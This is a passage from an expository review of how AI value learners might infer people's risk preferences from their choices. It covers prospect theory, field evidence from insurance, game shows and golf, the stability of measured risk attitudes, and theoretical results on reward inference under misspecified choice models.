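In all of these datasets, people saw exact numbers. Outside the laboratory, people often have to go by a description such as "steady but unexciting". *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (Marantz and Plonsky, 2025) studied 1,000 choices between gambles that a language model had rewritten as sentences without numbers. About 31 people made each choice, and their bonuses depended on what their chosen gambles paid.

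In one example, option A pays 1 for certain, while option B pays 5 with probability 0.23 and 2 otherwise. Anyone who saw the numbers should choose B, because even its worse outcome beats A. But the descriptions presented A as consistent but without surprises, and B as suited to risk-takers who want a larger gain. Both are accurate, and a cautious person who read only the descriptions could sensibly choose A.

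After further training on these choices and on choices between numerical gambles, OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted the percentages in 100 new problems with a squared error of 0.0110. There was little room for improvement, because with only 31 answers per problem, even a perfect model would have an expected error of about 0.008 wherever people were evenly split. A model that used features taken from BEAST did worst, with an error of 0.0395. On numerical gambles, however, BEAST-GB had a slightly lower error than GPT-4o (about 0.009 against 0.0104). Marantz and Plonsky think this may mean people handle words and numbers differently, although the language model may also have been bad at extracting BEAST's features from text.

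Some of the descriptions were meant to stress a gamble's advantages and others its disadvantages, to make people more or less likely to choose it. To predict choices in this dataset well, a model therefore has to learn how slanted wording affects people. A value learner that treated these choices as direct evidence of what people want would mistake the effects of the wording for preferences.

### How many mechanisms?

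BEAST has several mechanisms, and the mixture of theories has two curves, two weighting functions and a rule for blending them. In *How Many Mechanisms?*, Seror (2026) asks whether a few simple rules could organise people's choices instead, and uses eight rules with no adjustable numbers. One rule is to choose the gamble with the better worst outcome, and another is to choose the one whose most likely payoff is higher. Others involve comparing the payoffs that contrast most, or avoiding regret. The last two are to take the left option and to take the right option.

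For each person, he matches choices to rules in the way that relies most heavily on a few rules, then squares each rule's share of the choices and adds up the squares. If one rule explains all of Marta's choices, the index is 1. If two rules each explain half of them, it is 0.5² + 0.5², or 0.5. The left and right rules together can always explain every choice, so nobody can score below about 0.5.

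Among 686 people in the 2018 competition data, the average index was 0.545, and the left and right rules alone would have given 0.517. The other six rules therefore add only 0.028. Four of them recover 90 per cent of this gain, and the comparison of the most contrasting payoffs recovers about 40 per cent by itself. The gain was even smaller in the 2015 data, at 0.006. Seror notes that the rules are a way of organising the choices and that people may not use them.

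He also fitted standard models to the same people and simulated their choices. For 62 per cent of people, the real choices were significantly more concentrated on a few rules than cumulative prospect theory could produce, and for BEAST the figure was 53 per cent. When he allowed for each person having seen only about 25 different problems, the figure for prospect theory fell to 23 per cent. His version of prospect theory also left out loss aversion, so the result is weak evidence against the full theory.

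In a third dataset, with 139 people who made 70 choices each, he could use a model that gave each person their own kind of reference point. Only 1.4 per cent of people made choices that were more concentrated than that model could produce. The test might have missed real differences because each person made so few choices, but the result suggests that a model with the right reference point for each person can explain much of what the simple rules explain.

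### What accurate predictions leave open

BEAST explains more than 90 per cent of the variation in how often people choose each gamble. Srivastava and Sifar (2022), in *Over precise predictions cannot identify good choice models*, find this surprising because risky choices are partly random. Averaging over many people removes much of this randomness, so the percentage who choose a gamble is easier to predict than any one person's choice. If 60 per cent of people take a gamble, a model that predicts exactly 60 per cent is perfect by the competitions' standard, but an assistant that used it to guess each person's choice would still be wrong about four people in ten.

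Language models have taken prediction without theory furthest. Centaur, published in 2025, is a version of Meta's Llama model that researchers trained on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments, including many on gambles. It predicted behaviour in several kinds of experiment that were missing from its training data. Smaller models and models without the extra training were less reliable on these. The researchers presented Centaur as a step towards a single model of human thought. Psychologists led by Jeffrey Bowers objected that it can recall strings of hundreds of digits, which ordinary people can't. A model can evidently match many human choices without sharing human limits, and a test that only counts correct predictions on similar experiments wouldn't reveal this.

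Centaur predicts what people will choose, including their mistakes, but it has no separate part that represents what they want, which is a further problem for a value learner. BEAST-GB has recognisable parts, such as BEAST's best estimate of the average payout, but someone still has to decide which parts matter to the person. For example, Marta might want to break a habit of imagining the worst but care about avoiding regret for its own sake.

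Even models that resemble classical theories can imply different things about what people want. The best single utility curve that Peterson and colleagues found under expected utility treats gains and losses differently on every problem. The mixture of theories has two utility curves, only one of which is loss-averse, and that curve's influence depends on the gambles being compared. The two models predict the same majority choice on most problems. But a system that maximised the first model's curve would always protect people from losses, while the second model gives no reason to maximise one of its curves rather than the other.

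Suppose Marta turns down an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 but accepts similar bets for a few dollars. The mixture could predict both choices by switching curves. She may mind only losses large enough to affect her life, in which case a system that invests her savings should respect the switch. Or large numbers on a screen may make her nervous, and she would rather the system ignored her nervousness. More choices of the same kind would improve the prediction but wouldn't show which explanation is true. There is a formal proof that behaviour alone can't settle questions like this.

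## Behaviour outside the laboratory and the stability of measured risk attitudes

People rarely choose between options with stated odds. A value learner would mostly observe choices such as buying insurance, changing jobs or deciding when to leave for the airport. It would often have to predict one kind of choice from another, for example using a person's insurance choices to predict how they will save. This only works if the models describe behaviour outside the laboratory and if a person's risk attitude is roughly the same in different situations.

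### Insurance deductibles

A deductible is the part of an insurance claim that customers pay themselves. Sydnor (2010), in *(Over)insuring Modest Risks*, found that most buyers of home insurance choose a low deductible, even though the extra cover costs much more than it pays out on average. When he fitted a standard model to their choices, he got implausibly high levels of risk aversion.

Suppose Marta has a 4 per cent chance of making a claim this year, and can pay extra to lower her deductible from $1,000 to $500. This saves her $20 on average. The table shows the most she would pay for the lower deductible under different theories, using Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates and leaving out the part of the premium she pays either way.

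| Theory | Most she would pay |
|---|---|
| Expected utility (Bernoulli's logarithm, wealth of $100,000) | $20 |
| S-shaped curve alone | $11 |
| S-shaped curve and probability weights | $30 |
| Probability weights alone | $48 |
| Probability weights and loss aversion, if the premium doesn't feel like a loss | $109 |

The S-shaped curve makes her less willing to insure, because it is convex for losses. Loss aversion makes no difference if she counts both the premium and the deductible as losses. It matters only if she is so used to paying premiums that they no longer feel like losses, while a deductible still would. So if people pay $100 for this cover, the most likely explanation within prospect theory is probability weighting, perhaps combined with loss aversion and a reference point that already includes the premium.

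In *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2012) modelled deductible choices using both ordinary risk aversion and distorted probabilities, and found that people substantially overweight small probabilities. But Marta would make the same choice if she instead overestimated her chance of a claim, and insurance records don't include customers' beliefs.

The same pattern appears in flood insurance as in ordinary home insurance. Collier, Schwartz and colleagues studied more than 100,000 American households with flood insurance, and over 94 per cent had chosen one of the two lowest of six deductibles. Expected utility theory can explain these choices only with a median "relative risk aversion" of 108, on a scale where Bernoulli's logarithm has a value of 1. Someone with $100,000 and a value of 108 would pay about $9,400 to avoid an even chance of winning or losing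 $10,000.

People who fear risk this much should insure fully against disasters. In the flood data, 77 per cent of households did cover at least the cost of replacing their home. But in *Coverage Neglect in Homeowners Insurance*, Cookson, Gallagher and Mulder (2024) studied contracts from 24 insurers in Colorado and found that most homeowners had too little cover to rebuild after a total loss. The shortfall varied widely between insurers, even among customers with similar characteristics. This suggests that the amount of cover people have depends partly on their insurer, as well as on their attitude to risk.

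It also makes newer estimates harder to interpret. Jung and Jung (2025), in *Economics of Property Insurance*, estimated risk aversion from the contracts of millions of American households. They assumed that insurers choose the best terms given each property's risk and each household's preferences. If many buyers don't notice how much cover they have, researchers using such a model could mistake inattention for risk tolerance.

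### A game show with known odds

Mistaken beliefs are a much weaker explanation for choices on the television show *Deal or No Deal*, because the odds are on the screen. In the Dutch edition, 26 briefcases hold prizes from €0.01 to €5 million. The contestant picks one to keep without looking inside, then opens the others in stages, ruling out the prize in each. After each stage, a "banker" offers her a guaranteed sum to stop playing.

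*Deal or No Deal?* (Post, van den Assem and colleagues, 2008) analysed the decisions of 151 game-show contestants from the Netherlands, Germany and the United States. In the Dutch edition, where the average prize was about €400,000, contestants accepted 31 per cent of offers if their luck had been neither very good nor very bad. They accepted only 14 per cent after bad luck and 25 per cent after good luck. In the usual version of expected utility theory, the events that led up to a choice shouldn't affect what someone chooses.

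Post and colleagues explain this with a reference point that adjusts too slowly. In their example, a contestant has two briefcases left, containing €25,000 and €75,000. They use the 1992 values for curvature and loss aversion, with ordinary probabilities.

| Luck so far | Reference point | How she sees the two prizes | Lowest offer she would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | €50,000 | Lose €25,000 or gain €25,000 | €44,169 |
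| Bad | €75,000 | Lose €50,000 or break even | €52,255 |
| Good | €25,000 | Break even or gain €50,000 | €47,745 |

After bad luck, a person still hopes for the larger sum she used to expect, so both prizes look like losses and she seeks risk. After good luck, neither prize looks like a loss, so loss aversion no longer makes her cautious.

One Dutch contestant, Frank, lost his last large prize in the seventh round, and the average of his remaining prizes fell from €102,006 to €2,508. Two rounds later he turned down €6,000 for an even chance of €10 or €10,000, and won €10. Prospect theory explains why he became reckless, but with the 1992 estimates it predicts slightly less risk-taking than he showed. Even with a reference point of €10,000, the most favourable to the theory, it predicts that he would accept any offer above about €5,500, or about €5,900 if he also weighted probabilities.

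The theory is worse at explaining why Susanne, a lucky German contestant, refused €125,000 for an even chance of €100,000 or €150,000. Post and colleagues suggest that people in her position feel they are playing with someone else's money. But if she counted both prizes as gains, the concave part of the curve implies she should have taken the offer.

Their version of prospect theory matched 85 per cent of the Dutch decisions, compared with 76 per cent for expected utility. This comparison is somewhat biased towards prospect theory, because it had more adjustable parameters and they tested both models on the decisions they had used to fit them.

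Unlucky contestants also play for smaller sums, which could make them less cautious. To test this, Post and colleagues had students play for real money, with an average prize of about €40 in one experiment and €400 in another. Students stopped at round 6.9 on average in both experiments. Prize size seemed to matter much less than whether luck had raised or lowered a student's expectations.

This is good evidence that the reference point depends on recent history. It provides little evidence about probability weighting, which Post and colleagues left out of their model. They also concede that the choices could fit an unusual utility curve with convex sections and a shape that changed with earlier outcomes. Research on other editions of the show is less favourable to prospect theory. According to Post and colleagues, one analysis of the British show found no loss aversion, and another analysis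 of the British and Italian shows found no sign that contestants overweight small chances of a large prize.

A learner that recorded only Frank's final choice would infer that he likes risk. It would also need data on what he had just lost to infer that he might choose differently the next day.

### Professional golf

Golf offers an unusual advantage because the rules determine what the players should want. A professional in a standard tournament tries to complete 72 holes in as few strokes as possible. Each hole has a "par", the number of strokes a professional typically needs, but par has no effect on who wins. Making a putt saves one stroke whether it is for par or for a "birdie", which is one stroke better than par.

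*Is Tiger Woods Loss Averse?* (Pope and Schweitzer, 2011) studied 2.5 million putts by 421 professionals. Golfers made birdie putts about 2 percentage points less often than comparable putts for par. In 2,828 matched pairs of putts, taken from within an inch of each other on the same hole in the same round, golfers made 88 per cent of the par putts and 83.5 per cent of the birdie putts.

In Pope and Schweitzer's model, golfers use par as a reference point and decide how hard to concentrate. Making a birdie putt gains 1 unit, while making a par putt prevents a loss of λ units. If λ is above 1, concentration is worth more on the par putt. Golfers also seemed more cautious on birdie putts than on par putts. When they missed from more than 270 inches (about seven metres), their birdie putts were more likely to stop short of the hole, which usually leaves an easier next putt. This fits the prediction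 that people avoid risk more for gains than for losses, although the overall benefit for the next putt was tiny.

Learning is the main rival explanation. A golfer putting for par has often already putted on that green, or has played a shorter shot onto it and watched the ball roll. Allowing for earlier putts reduced the gap by 20 to 30 per cent. When Pope and Schweitzer allowed for the shot onto the green, either by looking only at long shots or by adjusting for shot length, the gap fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 percentage points. This was still statistically significant, but learning could account for most of the original gap.

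Pope and Schweitzer reply that learning can't explain why the gap shrinks during a tournament. Among golfers who played all four rounds, it fell from 4.6 percentage points in the first round to 2.1 in the last. They think that by the last round golfers pay less attention to par and more to their rivals' scores. But golfers also know the greens better after three days, so watching one more shot may teach them less. The shrinking gap is therefore weaker evidence for loss aversion than Pope and Schweitzer suggest.

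If loss aversion causes part of the gap, a learner that treated effort as a sign of value would conclude that golfers care more about par than about birdies. Tiger Woods has said that he considers big par putts more important than birdie putts. Yet Pope and Schweitzer estimate that the average golfer would save more than one stroke per tournament by putting as accurately for birdie as for par. Saving one stroke per tournament in 2007 would have earned the top 20 golfers about $640,000 more each. Golfers may not be able to concentrate fully on every putt, but that doesn't explain why they would save their concentration for par putts.

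### Does one measurement predict another?

These studies compare groups of choices, but a learner has to predict what one person will do. A common laboratory measure, designed by the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury, is a list of ten choices between a safer and a riskier option. In the first row, the safer option has a 10 per cent chance of paying $2.00 and otherwise pays $1.60, while the riskier one has the same chance of paying $3.85 and otherwise pays $0.10. The chance of the larger payment rises by ten percentage points with each row. Someone who cares only about the average payout switches to the riskier option in the fifth row, and more cautious people switch later.

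Other methods ask people to set a price for a gamble or pick a favourite from a menu. If all of them measure the same attitude, someone who seems cautious by one method should seem cautious by the others. Andreas Pedroni and colleagues tested this in *The Risk Elicitation Puzzle* (2017) by giving 1,507 people six behavioural tasks. How cautious each person appeared varied between methods, and so did the ranking of people by caution. The fitted parameters of cumulative prospect theory were also inconsistent across methods. These inconsistencies arose partly because people used different strategies in different tasks.

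In *Risk Preference Shares the Psychometric Structure of Major Psychological Traits* (2017), Renato Frey and colleagues gave participants 39 measures of three kinds: questions about their willingness to take risks, tasks with money at stake, and questions about how often they did risky things such as smoking. Answers about willingness correlated only weakly with behaviour in the tasks. But those answers shared a common factor, which also extended to risky activities in daily life. When 109 participants returned six months later, this factor was more stable than the results from the money tasks.

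A plain question may therefore reveal more about a person than a carefully designed gamble. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) reviews ways to measure risk attitudes and describes a similar, earlier finding by Thomas Dohmen and colleagues. In their survey of about 22,000 Germans, asking people how willing they were to take risks gave a fairly reliable estimate of their general attitude. Smoking, traffic offences, choice of occupation and participation in sports also predicted that attitude, as well as what people did in experiments with real money.

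Some of this agreement may come from people thinking about their own behaviour when they answer. A smoker who remembers that she smokes may rate herself as more willing to take risks, so her answer partly describes the behaviour it is supposed to predict. The experiments with real money are better evidence. But Clatterbuck and colleagues also quote a 2014 review by Holt and Laury that found little evidence of a link between choice tasks and the everyday risks people say they take. Both findings could be true if the link exists on average but is too weak to reveal much about one person.

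Even people's self-reported willingness to take risks varies across areas of life. Dohmen and colleagues asked about careers, sports, driving, health and money as well as risk in general, and found correlations of about 0.5 between the answers. One common factor explained about 60 per cent of the variation. A correlation of 0.5 is substantial, but predicting one answer from another would still often lead to mistakes. If answers follow a normal distribution and two people are picked at random, the one more willing to take risks with money is also more willing to take risks with health only about two times in three.

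### The case against fitted curves

The economists Daniel Friedman, Mark Isaac, Duncan James and Shyam Sunder argue in *Risky Curves* (2014) that researchers should stop relying on curves like these. After decades of work, they say, nobody has shown that a curve fitted to a person's choices predicts that person's behaviour in new settings better than simple rules do. Estimates change with the method and the context, and sometimes change within minutes for the same person. They propose assuming at first that each extra dollar is worth the same to a person, then looking at the opportunities and constraints the person faces, which an observer can often see.

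Marta's commute shows why this could work better. If she avoids the motorway only because she fears missing her shift, a system using a curve fitted to her weekday choices would send her down the back road on Sunday too. A learner with information about the shift would choose the right road on both days without a special curve. Insurance choices could have similar causes. A mortgage lender may insist on full cover, and the insurer seems to affect how much cover people have, as in Colorado.

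The best reply is that constraints don't explain everything. Contestants on *Deal or No Deal* with the same briefcases left and the same offer still tend to choose differently depending on what they have just won or lost. When Post and colleagues multiplied the prizes by ten in their student experiments, expected utility needed a new curve, stretched roughly in proportion to the prizes, but the estimates for prospect theory stayed about the same. This supports the criticism of ordinary utility curves, but suggests that a model with a reference point can do better. However, the students played the same game at both prize levels, so this is a much easier test than predicting their insurance choices.

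Noise may also make people look less consistent than they are. Suppose two tests measure exactly the same attitude, but each is so noisy that its results correlate at only 0.5 when it is repeated. The correlation between the two tests will also be only 0.5 on average. This could explain some of the disagreement between methods, but probably not all of it, because Pedroni and colleagues tried to account for such problems and still found that people were inconsistent.

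Friedman and colleagues seem right that a learner shouldn't apply a curve from laboratory gambles to the rest of someone's life. But the stable self-reports are evidence that people differ in their general willingness to take risks, even if no curve has captured this well.

### Which data a value learner should collect

Clatterbuck and colleagues wrote their review for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, with funding from OpenAI, to help developers match AI agents to users' risk attitudes. They advise against relying on choices between hypothetical gambles and prefer observed behaviour and general self-reports.

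In a 2002 experiment, Holt and Laury found that people were more cautious with real payments than with imaginary ones, and that raising the stakes made them more cautious only when the payments were real. A developer could correct for this if everyone became more cautious by about the same amount. But different methods of measuring risk attitudes also rank people in different orders, which is a bigger problem because no single correction can fix it.

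The preferred sources have weaknesses too. If an assistant asks Marta how early she reached the airport on each of her last ten trips, she may not remember, or may remember only the flight she missed. Watching what she does avoids relying on her memory, but a record of her bookings may not include the other flights she considered. The assistant might also infer a preference when she just took the first option on the page.

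Clatterbuck and colleagues propose starting with a question like Dohmen's, in which users rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. The system would sort users into five groups and have a default behaviour for each. In their example, an assistant would get people who answer 0 or 1 to the airport six hours before an international flight. It would allow three hours for people who answer 4 to 6, and one hour for those who answer 9 or 10. The assistant would then adjust to each user's behaviour and feedback, but it would treat areas of life separately, so what it learned from a user's investments wouldn't affect its advice about their health.

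This is a sensible way to use noisy data, but Clatterbuck and colleagues say it needs more research. It also can't replace learning from choices. A score of 3 out of 10 doesn't show whether a 40-minute delay is four times or nine times as bad for Marta as a 10-minute one, and a system needs that information to choose a route. Her score could also reflect her beliefs or circumstances.

A value learner should therefore treat the self-report as a first guess and refine it using real choices like those the learner will have to make. For each choice, it should record which options the person saw, what she knew about the odds, what constraints she faced and what had happened to her recently. Marta's navigation app could ask how much she minds the risk of being late, check whether she is working that day, and count the traffic jams she has been in. After a bad delay, it could ask whether she would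 still have taken the motorway given only what she knew when she left.

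## Mathematical results on what can be inferred from choices

Even a careful record of someone's choices will mislead a learner that has the wrong choice model. Suppose Marta can save money by parking in a narrow alley, where there is a 1 per cent chance that a van scrapes her car. The repair would cost $1,000, so the risk costs her $10 on average. She values the saving and the risk separately, and follows prospect theory with the 1992 estimates, except that her value curve is straight on each side of zero. The 1 per cent chance gets a weight of about 0.04, and loss aversion multiplies the loss by 2.25. She therefore parks in the alley only if it saves her more than

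0.0397 × 2.25 × $1,000 ≈ $89

A learner that assumes expected utility would infer that a 1 per cent chance of a scrape is as bad for her as losing $89, and therefore that a scrape is as bad as losing about $8,900. This overstates the loss about ninefold. Simulated robots have made the same kind of error.

While the risk stays at 1 per cent, the learner predicts Marta's choices correctly, so nobody would notice the error. But if the chance of a scrape rose to one half, the system would give up a saving of almost $4,500 to keep her out of the alley, while Marta would give up about $1,020.

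Calling this a ninefold error assumes that a scrape is only as bad for Marta as its repair bill. If losing $1,000 really matters 2.25 times as much to her as gaining $1,000, loss aversion is part of her values and the learner has overstated the loss only about fourfold. If she would also stand by the extra weight she gives to unlikely harms, the system was right to give up $89 when the chance of a scrape was 1 per cent, and it goes wrong only when that chance changes. The calculation also relies on the 1992 weighting formula, which is least reliable for probabilities this small.

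### One record of behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, without further assumptions, a learner couldn't tell from Marta's behaviour whether the extra weight is a mistake. They describe a person as a reward function R and a "planner" p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. The symbol π stands for what the person would do in every possible situation. A planner and a reward function explain this behaviour if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the learner already knows π perfectly, so watching for longer wouldn't help.

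They then construct some strange explanations that fit any behaviour:

- The person wants nothing, and her planner produces π whatever the reward function is.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever π does and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing whatever π does and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

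A planner that ignores the reward function is compatible with every reward function, so behaviour alone can't rule any of them out.

There is also an opposite for every sensible explanation. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats R as p would treat −R. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Marta would behave exactly the same way whether she liked short journeys and usually chose well or liked long journeys and usually chose badly.

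Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the behaviour, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The strange explanations need only a few more lines of code than the behaviour, so they are among the simplest available. The opposite of a sensible explanation needs only a couple more minus signs than the sensible one. These results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language that makes the right answer very short.

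Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the strange ones because it needs information about which choices count as mistakes, and the behaviour doesn't contain that information. This seems plausible, but even if they are wrong, the problem of opposites remains, because a sensible explanation and its opposite are about equally simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a system does, its losses are at least half the maximum possible under some reward function. Human behaviour can't rule out such losses, though the result doesn't show that they are likely.

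### What could fill the gap

Armstrong and Mindermann think a learner needs **normative assumptions**, which are assumptions about what people want or how rational they are that observation can't supply. They don't conclude that value learning is hopeless, and even a weak assumption can help a lot. For example, assuming that people choose better options more often than worse ones rules out the hypothesis that Marta likes long journeys. The noisy-rational formula already includes this assumption.

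People infer each other's wishes all the time and often agree. The theorem applies to them too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that humans must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. A system could try to copy these assumptions, but they may help less with risk. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, in which people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais choices and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Most people would agree that Marta doesn't enjoy traffic jams, but they might disagree about whether she is wrong to give a 1 per cent risk extra weight.

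Information about how a person reaches a decision could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is playing as if his were even stronger, and she calls his bet. She may want to win the money and expect to, because her cards are strong. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and expect to lose because he seems confident. The two explanations have opposite reward functions but predict the same action. Someone who could see which information Alice used, and how, could tell them apart. With a human, this would require knowing what the signals in her brain mean.

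Asking Alice would be easier, but what people say is also behaviour, so treating her answer as honest and well informed is another normative assumption. The assumption is reasonable, and with it a system could ask Marta whether she still wants to avoid the alley after seeing that the risk costs $10 on average.

Using prospect theory to infer what a person wants requires a further assumption about whether loss aversion and probability weighting are biases, which belong to the planner, or things the person cares about, which belong to the reward function.

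### How much a wrong choice model matters

No choice model will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct one leads to nearly correct inferences about people's values. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one. Both assume that the correct choice model would identify a single reward function, which sets aside Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

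The discouraging result covers people who choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how much to stake on a bet. For any set of observed actions and any choice model, there is a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose reward function the learner gets badly wrong, with a squared error more than half of the largest possible error. This holds even if every observed action is the one the person was most likely to take.

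Hong and colleagues give an example with actions between 0 and 1 and an unknown number θ, also between 0 and 1, where a high θ means that the person prefers high actions. Suppose the learner sees one action close to 1 and infers a θ close to 1. Suppose also that people with θ below 0.001 are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose an action in a tiny interval around the one the learner saw. If the interval is narrow enough, this habit hardly changes their overall behaviour, yet it makes a θ near 0 the best explanation of what the learner saw. Hong and colleagues admit that such a person is contrived, because the habit has to match the data exactly.

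The encouraging result requires the probability of each action to change smoothly as the reward function changes. Roughly, if raising the value of chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must never make vanilla more likely again. Formally, the logarithm of each probability must be strongly concave in the reward parameters, and a number c measures how strongly. Then

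average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the choice model

The choice model's error is the average divergence between the person's choice probabilities and the model's, in the situations the person actually meets. Halving this divergence halves the bound on the squared error, although the actual error may not fall every time the model improves.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. Suppose the learner uses the noisy-rational formula to infer how bad a loss is from choices in which the loss has probability p. Then c can be at most β²p²/4, which makes the bound 2,500 times looser for a 1 per cent risk than for an even chance. The bound is looser because an unlikely scrape could be much worse than the learner thinks without changing Marta's choices much.

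Hong and colleagues name prospect theory as a human bias but prove no theorem about it. Their closest result covers people who misjudge probabilities and limits the error in the choice model to a multiple of the error in the probabilities. If Marta's weights worked like beliefs, she would treat a 1 per cent chance as 4 per cent and the remaining 99 per cent as 96. With two actions, rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the result guarantees only that the error in the choice model, measured as a divergence, is at most 24. A model could satisfy this bound while assigning a probability of one in 26 billion to something Marta always does. The result also doesn't cover loss aversion, which isn't a belief about probabilities.

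Hong and colleagues' experiments are more reassuring. In small mazes, they made a simulated person overestimate her chance of moving in the direction she chose, and the error in the inferred reward stayed small when the error in the choice model was small. They also collected data from ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game and trained a program to imitate them. As they gradually moved the learner's choice model towards this program, the inferred location of the landing pad became more accurate. But each experiment had only one unknown number, and the learner's choice model moved directly towards the correct choice model. Adding prospect theory to a learner, by contrast, might fix one error and leave others.

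*Human irrationality* (2021) also found, in simulations, that assuming people are noisily rational when they are biased in some other way harmed inference much more than the biases themselves did. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward because she can't see far enough ahead to notice another one. A learner that assumes she considered both rewards concludes that the one she missed can't be much better.

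The encouraging theorem compares the person's choices with what the model would predict *if it were given her true reward function*, which nobody can observe. It therefore doesn't imply that whichever model predicts choices best will also give the most accurate values. Suppose parking in the alley saves Marta $50, β is 0.05 per dollar, and she parks there about 12 per cent of the time. Given the true cost of a scrape, the noisy-rational model is a poor model of her, because it predicts 88 per cent. But if the learner fits the cost to her choices, it estimates $8,900, and the model then predicts 12 per cent exactly.

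### Which errors leave the inferred values usable

A learner may not need the exact reward function. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider two standards it could meet. The inferred reward function could have the same best behaviour as the true one, or it could rank every possible way of behaving in the same order. With unlimited data, a learner that assumes noisy-rational choice has these guarantees:

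| How the person really chooses | Same best behaviour? | Same full ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy-rational, with a different β | Yes | Yes |
| Some other pattern of errors, but the best action is always the most likely | Yes | No |
| The most likely action is sometimes not the best | No | No |
| Noisy-rational, but with different probabilities in mind | No | No |

A learner that assumes people choose perfectly has no guarantee if a person departs from that model in any way. This supports using the noisy-rational formula instead, since it at least tolerates many kinds of random error.

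It isn't robust to prospect theory, though. If Marta's true reward is money, the best action is to use the alley whenever it saves her more than $10, but she will usually refuse when it saves her between $10 and $89. The same problem arises with anyone whose attitude to risk makes them usually turn down the gamble with the higher expected reward. "No" in the table means only that the learner has no guarantee, and Skalse and Abate note that some of the negative results may not hold if the learner can rule out some reward functions in advance.

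Chance causes another problem even if Marta really is noisy-rational and knows the odds. In that case, her choices depend only on the average reward of parking in the alley. Suppose we add 99 to the reward for being scraped and subtract 1 from the reward for parking there safely. At a 1 per cent risk, the average doesn't change:

0.01 × 99 − 0.99 × 1 = 0

Marta would therefore behave the same way. But at a 2 per cent risk the average rises by 1, and it would have risen by a million if we had used 99 million and 1 million. So two reward functions that no choice at 1 per cent could distinguish can give very different averages at 2 per cent.

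In 2022 Skalse and Abate expected that nearly correct probabilities would usually lead to nearly correct values. In their longer article, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they measure the difference between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. They show that if a system learns a reward function under one set of odds and uses it under another, the difference can reach the maximum of 1, however similar the odds are. This is a worst case, and any sensible learner would reject a reward function in which parking safely costs a million dollars. But the result is a good reason to observe people's choices at several odds. The article cites a 2021 result by Haoyang Cao and colleagues that combining behaviour from several environments narrows down the possible reward functions.

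The article also shows that none of the standard choice models is guaranteed to tolerate small arbitrary changes in behaviour. This is compatible with Hong and colleagues' result because the two groups measure errors in rewards differently. If someone barely prefers A to B, a tiny change in her behaviour can make her seem to barely prefer B to A. Hong and colleagues would count this as a small error because both preferences are weak. Skalse and Abate count it as a complete reversal because they ignore the overall strength of preferences and look only at their pattern. Their measure is too harsh if the person doesn't care, but reasonable if she cares a lot and her choices are very noisy.

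### Separating curvature, weighting and loss aversion

Some explanations that look the same in one kind of choice look different in another. Suppose a researcher finds the certain amount y that Marta thinks is as good as a chance p of winning x. In prospect theory,

v(y) = w(p) × v(x)

The equation still holds if we raise v and w to the same power. With the 1992 estimates, v(x) is x^0.88 and w(0.5) is 0.421, so an even chance of $100 is worth $37 to her. A linear value function with a weight of 0.374 also gives $37. The same substitution works for every prize and probability, so we can't separate the curvature of her value function from her probability weighting, even with unlimited choices between single-prize gambles and certain amounts.

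Gambles with two prizes can distinguish the curved version from the straight one, because they require adding values together, and raising a sum to a power isn't the same as raising each part and then adding. The trade-off method uses such gambles. For an even chance of $200 or $100, the curved version predicts that Marta will want $141 and the straight version predicts $137. But if her answers vary with a standard deviation of $20, she would need to answer about 120 times before the difference between the predictions was twice the standard error of her average answer. A learner that relies on ordinary choices may never get data this precise, and would have to assume a formula for the curve or the weights.

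Changing the probability of a loss is also informative. The table shows what a learner that assumes expected utility would infer in the earlier alley example at each probability of a scrape.

| Chance of a scrape | Saving at which Marta is indifferent | Inferred cost of a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $89 | $8,900 |
| 10% | $383 | $3,800 |
| 50% | $1,021 | $2,000 |
| 100% | $2,250 | $2,250 |

The inferred costs disagree, so the learner can detect that its model is wrong. A learner that used prospect theory with a linear value function could also recover the weights. A scrape that is certain to happen has a weight of 1, so dividing the other savings by $2,250 gives weights of 0.04, 0.17 and 0.45.

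But the $2,250 combines the cost of the scrape with loss aversion. We can separate them here only because we know the repair bill is $1,000. If the harm were an injury, there would be no bill, and these choices would show only the product of how bad the injury is and how much extra weight Marta gives to losses. Value learners face this problem with the harms that matter most. They might learn more from situations in which the person sees the same outcome as a gain, such as a treatment that removes an injury she has come to expect, but then they must know her reference point.

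### Why uncertainty can help

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, show that uncertainty can make preferences easier to learn. They study yes-or-no decisions that have a right answer, such as whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating someone who isn't having one, and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat someone who is. A doctor who minimises expected loss should treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c.

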